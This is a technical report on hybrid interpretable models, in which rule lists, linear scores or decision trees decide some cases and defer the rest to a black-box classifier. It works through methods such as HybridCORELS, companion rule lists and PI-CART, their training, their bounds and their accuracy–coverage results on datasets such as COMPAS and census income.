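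The drawback is that the black box cannot specialize in the cases deferred to it. The comparison can also be misleading if the black box has memorized training cases. If it made 15 errors in region C but would make 55 on 150 new applications, the real gap would be 3.3 percentage points instead of 30, and C would not be worth deferring at λ = 0.05.

In the reverse order, the developer trains the front end first, which fixes the boundary, and then trains a black box for the deferred cases. Training it on those cases alone could leave too little data. With 95% coverage on COMPAS, for example, a training set of 4,920 records would leave about 246. Ferry and colleagues therefore train the black box on every case but give the deferred ones more weight. Case i gets the weight

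w_i = exp(α·d_i) / Σ_j exp(α·d_j),

where d_i is 1 if the front end defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. At α = 0 every case counts equally, at α = 1 a deferred case counts 2.72 times as much as a covered one, and at α = 2 it counts 7.39 times as much.

They tested values of α from 0 to 10 on three datasets at five levels of coverage. With AdaBoost as the black box, α = 2 improved its held-out accuracy on deferred cases in 93% of the experiments. The largest gain at any α was 2.27 percentage points, on the employment data at 95% coverage. Specialization made little difference at low coverage, where most of the dataset is deferred. Too much specialization led to overfitting on the Adult data at very high coverage.

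This order prevents the front end from accounting for the black box's strengths. As in the COMPAS example, HybridCORELS assumes at this stage that the black box will make no avoidable errors. If no two loan applications were identical, D would look like the best region to defer under a 10% cap, with an expected reduction of 45 errors. The actual reduction would be about two, unless specialization helped a great deal.

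The training order also affects what an optimality certificate means. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, says the HybridCORELS certificate applies to the interpretable component. If the black box is trained first, that component is the best one for that black box, given the candidate rules and the required coverage. If the interpretable component is trained first, the whole hybrid is certifiably optimal only if the black box is perfect.

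Neither order was clearly more accurate. Most of the hybrids that beat the black box alone were trained front end first, mainly on COMPAS. On the employment data, the same order did worse than the alternatives at coverage above 85%. In one pair of employment models built from the same data split, the front-end-first hybrid was 74.0% accurate at 70.1% coverage, and the black-box-first hybrid was 73.7% accurate at 73.0% coverage.

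Heile and colleagues avoid choosing a single order by alternating. They train a black box, fit a tree that can defer to it, give more weight to the deferred cases and train the next black box with the new weights. They repeat this until the deferred set is empty or stops shrinking, or until they reach a maximum number of trees. A deferred case has weight 1, and a covered case at distance r from the deferred region has weight

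(1 − μ)(1 + r)^(−k),

where μ and k are settings. Covered cases near the boundary therefore count more than distant ones, on the reasoning that nearby cases can help the black box generalize. If k = 0, distance has no effect and the formula gives the same relative weights as the one from Ferry and colleagues, with 1 − μ in place of e^(−α).

A developer could also train both models at once, which in theory could give the best hybrid overall. Ferry and colleagues leave this for future work, because it would require a single framework for both models and would no longer work with whatever off-the-shelf black box a developer chose.

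### A bound on the hybrid's error

Ferry and colleagues also ask how much coverage a hybrid should have if the aim is to predict new cases well. They prove a bound on the probability that a hybrid with no training errors has a true error rate above ε. Let M be the number of training examples, t the coverage, |H_s| the number of possible simple models and |H_c| the number of possible complex ones. If the right region is known in advance, the probability is at most

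|H_s|·(t·e^(−ε) + 1 − t)^M + |H_c|·((1 − t)·e^(−ε) + t)^M + (1 − |H_s|)·(1 − t)^M + (1 − |H_c|)·t^M.

The first term covers the risk of picking a bad simple model. If a simple model is wrong on more than a share ε of covered cases, the chance that it gets all m covered training examples right is at most e^(−εm). Multiplying by |H_s| accounts for every simple model that could do this by chance, and averaging over the possible values of m gives the term. The second term does the same for the complex model and the deferred cases. The last two terms adjust for the unlikely event that all the training examples fall on one side of the boundary.

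The two main terms of the bound change in opposite directions as coverage rises, because more examples are left to test the simple model and fewer to test the complex one. The bound is therefore tightest at some intermediate coverage, which Ferry and colleagues call a "sweet spot". They find it by adding up the bound over all values of ε from 0 to 1 and choosing the coverage with the smallest total. The best coverage rises with more training data and falls with a larger set of complex models, because the black box then needs more examples to avoid overfitting.

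One example uses trees of depth three on 200 yes/no features, which gives about 3.11 × 10¹⁸ simple models. With 100 times as many complex models, 1,000 training examples and an error threshold of 10%, the formula gives about 0.04 at 47.5% coverage and 0.21 at 50%. At 70% it gives about 80 million, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that practitioners should take the exact sweet spot "with a grain of salt". The proof repeatedly adds the probabilities of separate failures as if they never overlapped, and it also adds them over every possible region if the region is not known in advance. The bound also becomes trivial at 0% and 100% coverage, so it cannot show whether a hybrid is better than either model alone.

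The proof also assumes that some hybrid predicts every case perfectly. That cannot be true of COMPAS if people with identical records have different outcomes, yet Ferry and colleagues consistently saw the best accuracy at intermediate coverage on that dataset. The result fits the idea behind the bound but is weak evidence for the bound. The formula distinguishes the simple and complex sides only by the number of models in each, so when there are more complex models than simple ones, the best coverage it gives is below 50%. On the two census datasets, hybrids matched the black box at about 70% coverage.

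They advise trying a range of coverage levels and measuring the results. They trained hybrids at 12 minimum coverage levels, from 10% to 97.5%, and used a validation set to keep those that no other hybrid beat on both accuracy and coverage. Because they had also used that set to tune the models, its scores were probably too optimistic. They therefore measured the selected hybrids again on an unused test set and drew the accuracy–coverage curve from those results.

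## Drawing the boundary with rules and linear scores

A penalty or cap on deferrals determines how many cases a hybrid defers. Which cases it defers also depends on the kind of interpretable model it uses, because each kind can draw only certain boundaries. A rule such as "no prior crimes and age 30 or over" marks off a box in the space of inputs, and inputs outside every box go to the black-box model. A linear score is a weighted sum of the features, and the hybrid defers cases whose scores fall in a middle band.

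### Hybrid rule sets

Wang designed the first of these front ends, and Wang and Lin developed it further. It has a set of positive rules and a set of negative rules. It predicts positive for an input that matches any positive rule and negative for one that matches only negative rules. Inputs that match no rule go to the black box.

A standard program for finding frequent combinations of conditions supplies the candidate rules. Each candidate doubles the number of possible rule sets, so 300 candidates already give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. The training algorithm therefore uses a random local search called simulated annealing:

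1. It starts with no rules, so the black box decides everything.
2. At each step it proposes a small change. With roughly equal probability, it removes a rule to simplify the model, adds a rule to raise coverage, or tries to correct an error.
3. To correct an error, it picks a training case that the hybrid gets wrong. If the black box made the mistake, the algorithm adds a rule that gives the right answer. If a positive rule made it, the algorithm removes that rule. If a negative rule made it, the algorithm either removes that rule or adds a positive rule to override it.
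4. It always accepts a change that lowers the objective. It accepts a change for the worse with probability exp((Λ_old − Λ_new) / T), where Λ is the objective and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. Early on, the search can therefore escape from a poor solution, and later it settles down.

The search uses two bounds to avoid models that cannot beat the best one found so far. Wang and Lin's objective, which the search minimizes, is the error rate plus α₁ for each condition in the rules, minus α₂ times coverage. Suppose α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.5, and the best hybrid so far has 15% error, five conditions and 70% coverage. Its objective is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.15. A hybrid with more than (−0.15 + 0.5) / 0.01 = 35 conditions would do worse even if it had no errors and full coverage. A hybrid with less than (0.01 + 0.15) / 0.5 = 32% coverage would also do worse, even with no errors and a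 single condition. When the current model has too many conditions, the algorithm removes a rule, and when its coverage is too low, the algorithm adds one.

A third bound discards rare candidates before the search begins. Wang and Lin state that, with N training cases, every positive rule in the best model covers at least Nα₁ of them and every negative rule at least Nα₁ / (1 − α₂). This seems to be a mistake. With 1,000 cases and the penalties above, the two minimums are 10 and 20. But adding a one-condition rule that is right about 8 cases the black box gets wrong would reduce the error term by 0.008 and add 0.004 for coverage, which together exceed the rule's 0.01 penalty. The proof omits the coverage lost when a rule is removed, and the correct minimum for both kinds of rule is Nα₁ / (1 + α₂), or about 6.7 here.

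The search never guaranteed the best model, so the slip doesn't undermine the reported results. But it does affect how to read the boundary, because the algorithm may defer a small group to the black box after throwing out a good rule for that group at the start.

### The census and juvenile models

One of Wang and Lin's examples predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. AdaBoost, which combines many weak models by weighted vote, is the black box:

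```
if       no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of
         education, no bachelor's degree, not in tech support
or       aged 41 or under, no capital gains, under 40 hours
         of work a week, not married to a civilian             then not above $50,000
else     ask AdaBoost
```

The two rules decide 71.6% of the test cases. The hybrid is 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. Since the hybrid and AdaBoost agree on every deferred case, the rules are about 0.8 points less accurate than AdaBoost on the cases they decide.

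Both rules are negative, so every prediction of a high income comes from AdaBoost. Whether this matters depends on the use. If a lender refused loans to people with low predicted incomes, most of the people it refused would get a readable reason. If a tax office audited people with high predicted incomes, nobody it audited would get one. The coverage figure of 71.6% does not show this difference.

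A front end with rules for only one outcome also has an advantage. Frost and colleagues point out that the order of such rules doesn't matter, so each rule is a sufficient explanation by itself. A person who matches the second census rule doesn't need to check the first.

The census boundary is weak evidence that the other 28.4% of people need a black box. In the same experiments, Wang and Lin trained decision trees with fewer than 30 leaves, and one matched this hybrid's 85.0% accuracy without sending anyone to a black box, though it is longer than two rules. AdaBoost was 0.6 points more accurate than the tree.

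The other example comes from a survey that asked children about their exposure to violence, and it predicts whether a child will commit delinquency. It has one rule of each kind:

- **Positive:** someone has attacked the child with a weapon, someone has threatened the child with a gun or knife, and the child's friends have deliberately damaged property.
- **Negative:** the child does not report an unarmed attack that seemed meant to kill or seriously injure, or friends who sold hard drugs or stole something worth over $50, and does not answer that all of their friends have damaged property.

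These rules classify 80.0% of cases, and the hybrid is 90.6% accurate, against 90.4% for XGBoost alone. The test set has about 805 children, so the difference is roughly two children. It is fair to conclude that the rules did not reduce accuracy, but not that they improved it.

A flaw in the rules is easy to spot because they are readable. Children could also refuse a question or answer "not sure", and the negative rule checks only that the answer was not "yes" (or "all of them"). A child who refused all four questions would therefore get a prediction of no delinquency.

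Here, too, a model without a black box did slightly better than the hybrid. Lasso, a linear model that drops features it doesn't need, was 90.9% accurate, but it kept 303 coefficients, so Wang and Lin reasonably regard it as a black box in practice. The ordinary trees were at most 88.6% accurate. If a model with 303 coefficients is too large to accept, the case for deferring some children is therefore stronger than in the census example.

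It is less clear which children to defer to the black box. Wang's earlier paper gives a different front end for the same survey, a single negative rule that covers 78% of cases and matches the black box's accuracy. The rule uses answers about attacks with a weapon, friends who hit people without reason, and friends who broke into vehicles or buildings. A child whose friends hit people but did none of the other things would go to the black box under the earlier rule and get a readable prediction under the later one.

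Wang also measured how much coverage the rules could reach before accuracy fell below the black box's:

| Black box | Juvenile | Credit card default | Recidivism | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82% | 91% | 82% | 10% |
| AdaBoost | 61% | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| XGBoost | 78% | 90% | 65% | 20% |

No hybrid in the table uses more than five rules. The coverage figures are probably somewhat high, because each is the maximum over many hybrids on the test set. They also depend on which black box the rules have to match. On recidivism, AdaBoost was 69% accurate and XGBoost 74%, which may help explain why rules could replace AdaBoost on more cases. But the strength of the black box is not the whole explanation, because the random forest was 73% accurate and gave the highest coverage of all.

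### Linear scores with a deferred band

The second front end in Wang and Lin gives each input a score w·x, the weighted sum of its features, and compares the score with two thresholds, θ₊ and θ₋. The prediction is

- positive if w·x ≥ θ₊
- negative if w·x ≤ θ₋
- the black box's prediction if the score lies in between.

Training has to choose the weights and both thresholds while taking account of what the black box would predict. If the black box predicts "positive" for a case, the hybrid will also predict "positive" unless the score is at or below θ₋, so only the lower threshold matters for that case. If the black box predicts "negative", only the upper threshold matters. The loss therefore has two parts:

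L = (1/N) × [ Σ φ(y(w·x − θ₋)) + Σ φ(y(w·x − θ₊)) ].

The first sum runs over the cases the black box labels positive, and the second over those it labels negative. The true label y is 1 or −1, and φ is a function that falls as its argument rises, such as log(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a case the black box labels positive has a score of 1.2 and thresholds of 0.70 and 1.98. If the black box is right, the score only has to stay above 0.70, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47. If the black box is wrong, the score must reach 1.98 to correct the mistake, and the loss is log(1 + e^(0.78)) ≈ 1.16. Training therefore gives more weight to cases the black box gets wrong.

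The full objective adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and a penalty of α₂(θ₊ − θ₋) on the width of the band. The objective is convex, so it has no false low points where a search could get stuck, and a standard method can get as close to the minimum as the developer wants. But the objective is only a substitute for the real aim. It uses the loss φ in place of errors and the width of the band in place of the number of people inside it. A narrow band can still defer many people if their scores cluster there.

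The two thresholds above come from a linear model that Wang and Lin fitted to the census data. Years of education, marriage to a civilian and an executive or professional job raise the score most, while having only a high-school diploma or never having married lowers it most. The linear model classifies 39.0% of cases, and the hybrid is 86.1% accurate, half a percentage point better than AdaBoost alone. Unlike the census rules, the linear model can also predict a high income without the black box. On the juvenile survey, a linear hybrid had the same 90.6% accuracy as the rule set and covered 85.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the rule set.

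A reader can work out from the weights whether a given person falls in the band, but the people in it are hard to describe, because very different combinations of features can add up to the same score. The band also has to sit between the high scores and the low ones. Suppose prior crimes matter much more for younger people, and a linear score is confidently wrong about young people with one prior crime. To defer that group, the thresholds would have to widen until the band also included everyone with a less extreme score.

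Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, extend the idea to problems with more than two classes. Their method, MALC, computes one linear score per class. It predicts class k if that class's score beats every other score by a margin θ_k:

w_k·x − w_j·x ≥ θ_k for every other class j.

If no class outscores the others by enough, the black box makes the prediction. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, so MALC becomes a single score with thresholds at θ₁ and −θ₂.

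As before, the loss depends on whether the black box gets the training case right. If it does, the hybrid is wrong on a case of class k only if some other class j wins by its margin, so the loss uses φ(w_k·x − w_j·x + θ_j). If the black box is wrong, the hybrid is right only if class k wins by its margin, so the loss uses φ(w_k·x − w_j·x − θ_k). The objective also penalizes the sum of the margins, because smaller margins defer fewer cases to the black box.

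In their main example, Rafique and colleagues predict which of five categories of illness, including "no illness", applies to a child under five in an Indian health survey. A random forest alone was 66.0% accurate. When five linear scores decided 77.7% of cases and the forest decided the rest, accuracy was 66.4%. One child first had animal or formula milk at 25 months, compared with an average of 4.3. That put the score for acute respiratory infection far enough ahead of the others to decide the prediction, which was correct. Rafique and colleagues rebalanced the data because some categories were much rarer than others, so the scores could decide a quite different share of cases among children in general.

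On two of the other datasets, which concern coupons and forest cover, accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose. Linear scores could not replace the black box over any large region without losing accuracy.

### Companion rule lists

With the methods so far, a developer who wants a different coverage has to train a new front end. Pan, Wang and Hara avoid this with the companion rule list, a single ordered list that works at several levels of coverage. The user can stop after any rule and send all remaining cases to the black box. Ferry and colleagues trained this example on the Texas employment data:

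```
if       older and female                              then not employed
else if  older and born in the country                 then not employed
else if  householder with no disability                then employed
else if  husband or wife with no disability            then employed
else if  cognitive difficulty, not householder's child then not employed
else     ask AdaBoost
```

The five rules together cover 75.8% of cases, and the hybrid that uses all of them is 73.7% accurate. A user who wanted rules to decide fewer cases could cut the list after the third rule, and AdaBoost would then decide for husbands and wives who match none of the first three.

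Training maximizes the area under the list's accuracy–coverage curve, minus a penalty for each rule. It doesn't maximize the accuracy of a single hybrid, because one list has to work at every level of coverage. The search is again random and local.

Each deferred region on the list contains the next one. A person covered by the first two rules gets the same prediction however far the user extends the list, so changing the coverage never reverses a decision made by a rule. The disadvantage is that the best hybrid at 75% coverage may not begin with the same rules as the best hybrid at 30%. A companion list has to compromise between them, which doesn't benefit a developer who already knows the right coverage.

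### Decision lists with a guarantee

None of these rule searches guarantees a limit on how far the result is from the best possible front end. Frost and colleagues prove such a limit for a greedy algorithm. The developer sets a target coverage and a minimum number of cases that each rule must cover. At every step, the algorithm considers the rules that cover enough of the still-undecided training cases and adds the one with the lowest share of mistakes. It stops when it reaches the target coverage, and the black box handles the remaining cases.

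The theorem compares the result with any other list that might exist. Suppose some list of k rules covers a share c of the training cases and is wrong on a share b of the cases it covers. Choose two numbers u and v with 0 < u < v < 1, set the minimum size of a rule to uc/k of the training cases, and set the target coverage to (1 − v)c. The algorithm then returns a list with

- at most k/u rules
- coverage of at least (1 − v)c
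- a share of mistakes of at most b/(v − u).

With u = 1/4 and v = 1/2, these become 4k rules, half the coverage and four times the share of mistakes.

The proof uses an averaging argument. Until the algorithm reaches its target, at least a share v of the other list's cases remain undecided. Some of that list's rules may have too few of these cases left to meet the minimum size, but together those rules cover at most a share u. The remaining rules cover at least v − u of the cases. Even if they made all of the other list's mistakes, their average share of mistakes would be at most b/(v − u), and the algorithm chooses a rule that is no worse than this average.

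The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The developer would have to know k and c to choose the right settings. The algorithm's candidate rules must also include every combination of up to k of the original rules and their negations, so that a single rule can express "the third rule applies and the first two don't". With 300 original rules and k = 3, there are about 36 million candidates.

The limits are also loose. If a three-rule list with 60% coverage and 5% mistakes exists, the theorem guarantees only a list of up to 12 rules with at least 30% coverage and at most 20% mistakes, which could easily be worse than the black box. These limits apply only to the training data. A separate result covers new cases, but it requires about 960,000 examples for four rules from a pool of 300, with 50% coverage and a tolerance of five percentage points at 95% confidence, and the largest dataset in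 the experiments had 41,188.

More important for the boundary, the algorithm chooses the rules without using the black box. In the loan example from the previous section, the simple model's error rates in regions A to D were 4%, 10%, 40% and 45%. If each region were a candidate rule, the algorithm would add them in that order. With a target of 90% coverage, it would defer only D to the black box, which was almost as bad there as the simple model. It would leave C to the simple model, although the black box would have prevented 45 errors there.

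The experiments went much better than the theorem promises. Frost and colleagues tested 13 datasets with 10 random splits each, and used as many rules as they could while keeping the validation error within half a percentage point of the black box's. On average the rules covered 68.6% of test cases, and the hybrid was 0.2 points less accurate than the black box. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Black-box accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Coverage | Rules |
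|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12.4% | 1 |
| Mushroom | 100% | 100% | 26.5% | 1 |
| Mammograms | 79.6% | 79.1% | 95.3% | 15 |
| Spambase | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 20 |
| COMPAS | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |
| FICO loans | 72.3% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 28 |

The three-rule list at the start of this report sent 57.3% of COMPAS cases to a random forest. With the 15 rules in the COMPAS row, almost no cases go to the black box. The two experiments used different versions of the data, so their accuracies aren't comparable, but most of the cases deferred by the three-rule list seem to have needed more rules rather than a black box. Similarly, three rules covered 63% of the mammogram cases in the earlier example, and 15 rules cover 95.3% at almost the same accuracy.

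Low coverage by the interpretable model doesn't prove that a black box is needed either. On the mushroom data, the most accurate "black box" was a decision tree, a type of model that people can often read. The hybrid sent it 73.5% of the mushrooms because the interpretable front end was one rule with a single condition.

### Branch and bound with a minimum coverage

With both Wang's rule sets and the companion lists, a developer can't reliably get the coverage they ask for. When Ferry and colleagues tested rule sets, the variation between runs mentioned in the previous section was so large that raising the penalty for deferring to the black box did not reliably increase coverage.

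They also trained companion lists with 10 different seeds. In half of the runs on COMPAS, a developer who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%, because the list had no coverage level in between. In half of the runs on the Adult income data, a developer who wanted at least 25% would have had to accept 50%. The data and settings were the same each time, so the boundary's position depended in large part on the random seed.

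HybridCORELS, the algorithm that Ferry and colleagues built in response, replaces the random search with branch and bound. It starts from an empty list and extends it one rule at a time, so the possible lists form a tree. With 300 candidate rules, there are more than two trillion ordered lists of length five, far too many to check one by one. For each partial list, the algorithm therefore computes a limit on how good any extension could be:

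(errors so far + unavoidable errors among the remaining cases) / n + γ × (number of rules + 1).

Suppose a two-rule list makes 30 errors on 1,000 training cases, and each rule adds a penalty of γ = 0.01 to the score. Suppose also that another 20 errors are unavoidable among the remaining cases because some people with identical features have different outcomes. Any extension of the list has at least three rules, so it scores at least 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. If the algorithm has already found a list that scores 0.075, it can discard all the extensions without evaluating them.

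The algorithm checks minimum coverage only when deciding whether to accept a list as the new best. If the list covers too few training cases, the algorithm keeps extending it. This makes coverage a strict requirement without weakening the proof of optimality. Coverage also varied very little between splits of the data.

That proof holds only when the search finishes. Ferry and colleagues limited each run to one hour of processor time and 8 GB of memory, and a run that reaches either limit returns the best list found so far, without the proof. Even when the search finishes, the list is the best only among those that can be built from the candidate rules. Each candidate had one or two conditions and covered at least 1% of the cases, and where there were too many, they kept the 300 that covered the most cases. As with Wang and Lin's pruning, a small group may end up with the black box because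 no rule for it was among the candidates.

HybridCORELS matched or beat both older methods on nearly every combination of dataset and black box. These four hybrids come from one split of the employment data, with AdaBoost as the black box:

| Method | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
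| HybridCORELS, front end first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

The test set has about 40,000 people, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points. The last three accuracies are too close to rank on one split. The rule set is clearly less accurate, though the random search that produced it might do better with another seed.

The hybrids' boundaries differ more than their accuracies. The rule set predicts that middle-aged people without a cognitive difficulty have jobs and that older people don't, so it defers all young people to AdaBoost. The other three lists rely mostly on a person's place in the household. They give a readable prediction for a young householder with no disability, whom the rule set defers. They defer a middle-aged lodger with no disability and no bachelor's degree, for whom the rule set gives a readable prediction. Whether a person appears to need AdaBoost can therefore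 depend on the hybrid.

The choice of objective also affects which cases the rules defer. Ferry and colleagues tried a version of HybridCORELS that minimized only the rules' error rate on the cases they covered. At about 80% coverage on the employment data, AdaBoost was then right on 60.4% of the deferred cases, compared with 71.9% under the normal objective, and the accuracy of the whole hybrid fell from 73.7% to 71.7%. The rules had reduced their own error rate by leaving most of the unavoidable errors to AdaBoost. The greedy algorithm of Frost and colleagues could have the same problem, since it also scores rules only on their own errors.

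A strict minimum can also distort the covered region. In both of those lists, the last rule was right only about 60% of the time. One of these rules covers people with a high-school diploma and no disability, and the list may well include them mainly because it had to reach 80%. A readable prediction isn't necessarily easy or accurate, so a developer should report each rule's accuracy beside it.

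### Choosing a front end

The methods compare as follows. The times come from the original experiments, which used different datasets and computers, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Front end | What a reader sees | Control over coverage | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | two sets of rules, positive first | indirect, and varies with the seed | 2 to 42 minutes |
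| Linear score | weights and two thresholds | indirect, through the width of the band | 26 seconds to 2.5 minutes |
| MALC | one set of weights and a margin per class | indirect, through the size of the margins | convex, like the linear score |
| Companion rule list | one list with several places to stop | a choice of levels, which vary with the seed | one random search for all levels |
| Greedy list (Frost and colleagues) | one ordered list, up to 28 rules in the tests | stops at a target, though the last rule can overshoot it | one pass through the candidate rules for each rule added |
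| HybridCORELS | one short ordered list | strict minimum on the training data | up to 1 hour and 8 GB per run |

If a regulator or a review team has fixed the coverage in advance, HybridCORELS is the natural choice, and the greedy list is an alternative that needs less computation. Tuning HybridCORELS adds a lot of computation. For the front-end-first version, Ferry and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings at each coverage level, which could take up to 27 hours of processor time per level. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* also lists scale as an important remaining challenge for exact methods, although solvers for one common class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

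Linear scores are quick to train and their quality doesn't depend on the random seed, but not everyone finds them readable. When Wang and Lin predicted cardiovascular disease in 12,907 patients, a Lasso model with 19 coefficients ranked patients better than two of their rule-based hybrids did, without a black box. A doctor who is happy to add up 19 terms has no reason to use those two hybrids, but they are still worth considering for one who wants rules that can be checked quickly.

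None of the rule-based methods allows a rule that ends in "defer". The rules describe the groups that the front end decides, and the deferred region is whatever remains. A reader can work out who is deferred from three rules, as with the people under 24 in the COMPAS example, but hardly anyone could do so from the 28 rules for the FICO loans. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, because a leaf that defers has its own path of conditions, just like a leaf that predicts.

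## Drawing the boundary with decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs by testing one condition at a time, such as whether a loan applicant has missed a payment. The results lead to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. In a hybrid, that output can be 0, 1 or "defer". If a lender's tree defers applicants who have missed a payment and changed jobs within two years, those two conditions describe that whole group. Everyone who follows the same path gets the same output, so the path to any leaf that predicts 0 or 1 is a sufficient explanation of the prediction.

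The tree's questions determine where the boundary can run, and its leaf labels determine which side each group falls on. A developer can therefore choose the questions with or without looking at the black box. Schwartz and colleagues tested how much difference this choice makes.

### Three ways to train the tree

Their first algorithm, PI-Branches, is an exact search for the tree with the lowest total penalty for errors, deferrals and leaves. It skips splits that cannot lower this total. With 1,000 training cases and γ = 0.01, an extra leaf adds the same penalty as 10 errors, so the search doesn't split a group whose penalty for errors and deferrals is already that low or lower.

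Exact search needs yes/no features and a lot of computing. It took about two hours per dataset on 16 processor cores and ran out of memory on the two largest of the 20 datasets. On 13 of the other 18, it proved its tree optimal at every penalty tested.

An optimal tree gives some information about the simple models that nobody built. Suppose a leaf defers m training cases, each deferral costs η errors and each extra leaf costs τ errors. Heile and colleagues prove that any tree that matches the black box's accuracy on those cases must have at least

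1 + ηm / τ

leaves. A smaller one would save more in deferrals than it cost in leaves, so the optimal tree would already contain it.

This guarantee can be weak. If a leaf defers 150 of 1,000 cases at a penalty of 0.05 per case, and an extra leaf counts as much as 10 errors, the formula gives 1.75. A replacement would then need at least two leaves, so a single extra question might be enough to match the black box there. If an extra leaf counts as much as only one error, the formula gives 8.5, and the replacement would need at least nine leaves.

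The second algorithm, CART-and-convert, starts by building a tree with CART, the greedy method from 1984. CART chooses questions that separate the labels, without using the black box. Once CART has built the tree, the algorithm prunes it and turns some leaves into deferrals, using the region-by-region rule. Schwartz and colleagues originally meant this as a simple baseline.

The third, PI-CART, is also greedy but takes the black box into account when it chooses each question. Ordinary CART can score a group by its entropy,

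H(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m),

where m is the share of positive cases. The score is zero if all the labels agree and about 0.69 if they are evenly split. PI-CART uses a version of this score that allows for deferral. For an evenly split group at λ = 0.05, the new score is 0.05 if the black box is always right there, but still 0.69 if the black box is only guessing. PI-CART therefore prefers questions that separate the cases the black box handles well from those it doesn't, and it takes no longer to run than CART.

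### Results on real data

Schwartz and colleagues trained each method at 20 penalty values between 0 and 0.5. To compute an aggregate score, they took the best test accuracy available at each minimum level of coverage and averaged it over all levels. They left out the two datasets where exact search ran out of memory and three artificial puzzles on which greedy methods are known to fail, as they do on the machine with two valves. On one of these puzzles, exact search scored 72.5 and CART-and-convert scored 51.6.

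The averages over the remaining 15 datasets were very close:

| | Exact search | CART-and-convert | PI-CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | 85.39 | 84.84 | 85.44 |
| Accuracy with coverage of at least 25% | 86.08 | 85.35 | 85.15 |
| Accuracy with coverage of at least 50% | 85.36 | 85.14 | 84.62 |
| Accuracy with coverage of at least 75% | 84.13 | 83.93 | 83.01 |

The aggregate scores differ by at most 0.60 points. PI-CART has the highest aggregate score but the lowest accuracy in every other row, so no method is clearly best.

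As expected, exact search did better than CART-and-convert on the training data, where its objective, excluding the leaf penalty, was 0.0046 lower on average. On held-out data it was 0.0034 higher, which suggests that the extra searching mostly fitted chance patterns.

The gaps are larger on individual datasets, but they go in different directions. PI-CART beat CART-and-convert by 11 points on sonar readings and lost to it by more than four on tic-tac-toe positions. The sonar test set has only about 63 cases, so 11 points is roughly seven predictions.

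Some of the agreement comes from datasets that could hardly have shown a difference between the methods. On five of the 15 datasets, the methods' aggregate scores are identical to one decimal place. In two of these five, on thyroid disease and software defects, at least 93% of the cases are negative, so always predicting "negative" already does well and there is little for deferral to improve.

The banknote dataset, another of the five, shows that a boundary can be misleading. It has four measurements per note, and Schwartz and colleagues reduced each one to "above the median" or "not above", which leaves only 16 possible inputs. The random forest they used as the black box took the same inputs, so a tree with 16 leaves could reproduce it exactly. Yet the hybrids they selected at all three coverage levels sent 20.6% of the test notes to the forest. None of those notes needed a black box.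 The hybrids deferred them because the penalty for doing so was smaller than the penalty for adding more leaves.

Using a tree instead of a rule list didn't make much difference to accuracy either. Schwartz and colleagues compared their trees with the lists from Frost and colleagues on 13 datasets at matched coverage. On the four datasets with more than 10,000 cases, accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points. The trees were more accurate by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average, but that lead came from small datasets with large margins of error.

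### How much a better tree could gain

Schwartz and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the methods perform so similarly. It compares CART-and-convert with an "oracle" that knows the best possible tree for every price. Let R̂ be the error rate of the CART tree when it never defers, and R* the error rate of the best tree that never defers. At any limit on deferral, the gap between the two accuracy–coverage curves that a price can trace is at most

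R̂(1 − 2R*) + δ + α.

Here δ is the loss from relabelling the leaves imperfectly, and it should shrink as the data grow. If CART has found the best tree, R̂ equals R*, and the first term is at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points, reached when both are 25%. If CART's error exceeds the best tree's by ε, the limit on this term becomes (1 + 2ε)² / 8.

The last term, α, measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread. Each permitted tree divides the inputs into regions, and some regions may contain more of the black box's errors than they would if the errors were spread evenly. The tree's score is the sum of these excesses divided by the number of cases, and α is the highest score that any permitted tree could have.

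In the earlier loan example, the black box made 96 errors on 1,000 applications. Region D had 100 applications, so an even spread would give it 9.6 errors, but it had 43. Region C had 0.6 more than its share, and A and B had fewer than theirs. The excess in C and D totals 34 errors, so α is at least 34/1,000, or 0.034.

The proof is easiest to follow when α and δ are both zero. The black box then has the same error rate in every region, and the loss z from deferring a case is that rate plus λ.

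1. The converted tree can always choose to defer nothing, at a cost of R̂, or everything, at a cost of z. Its total cost is therefore no more than the smaller of the two.
2. In any region, the majority label is wrong for at most half of the cases. Deferring the region therefore costs at least 2z for each error that the majority label would have made.
3. The oracle's total cost is therefore at least R* × min(1, 2z).
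4. The difference between the two is largest when z = R̂, where it equals R̂ − 2R̂R*.

The bound is too loose to explain the results. A tree that never defers has an error rate of R̂, and no hybrid can have an error rate below zero, so the gap could never be much more than R̂. When R̂ and R* are both 5%, the theorem only lowers that limit from 5 points to 4.5. The measured differences averaged under one point, and they are much better evidence that CART-and-convert is good enough than the theorem is.

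The reasoning behind the theorem still helps interpret the boundary. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere, the rule is to defer in any region where the tree's error rate exceeds a fixed threshold. The black box affects the threshold, but only the tree's error rates determine which regions cross it first. The boundary would then show where this tree is inaccurate, but not where the black box is especially good.

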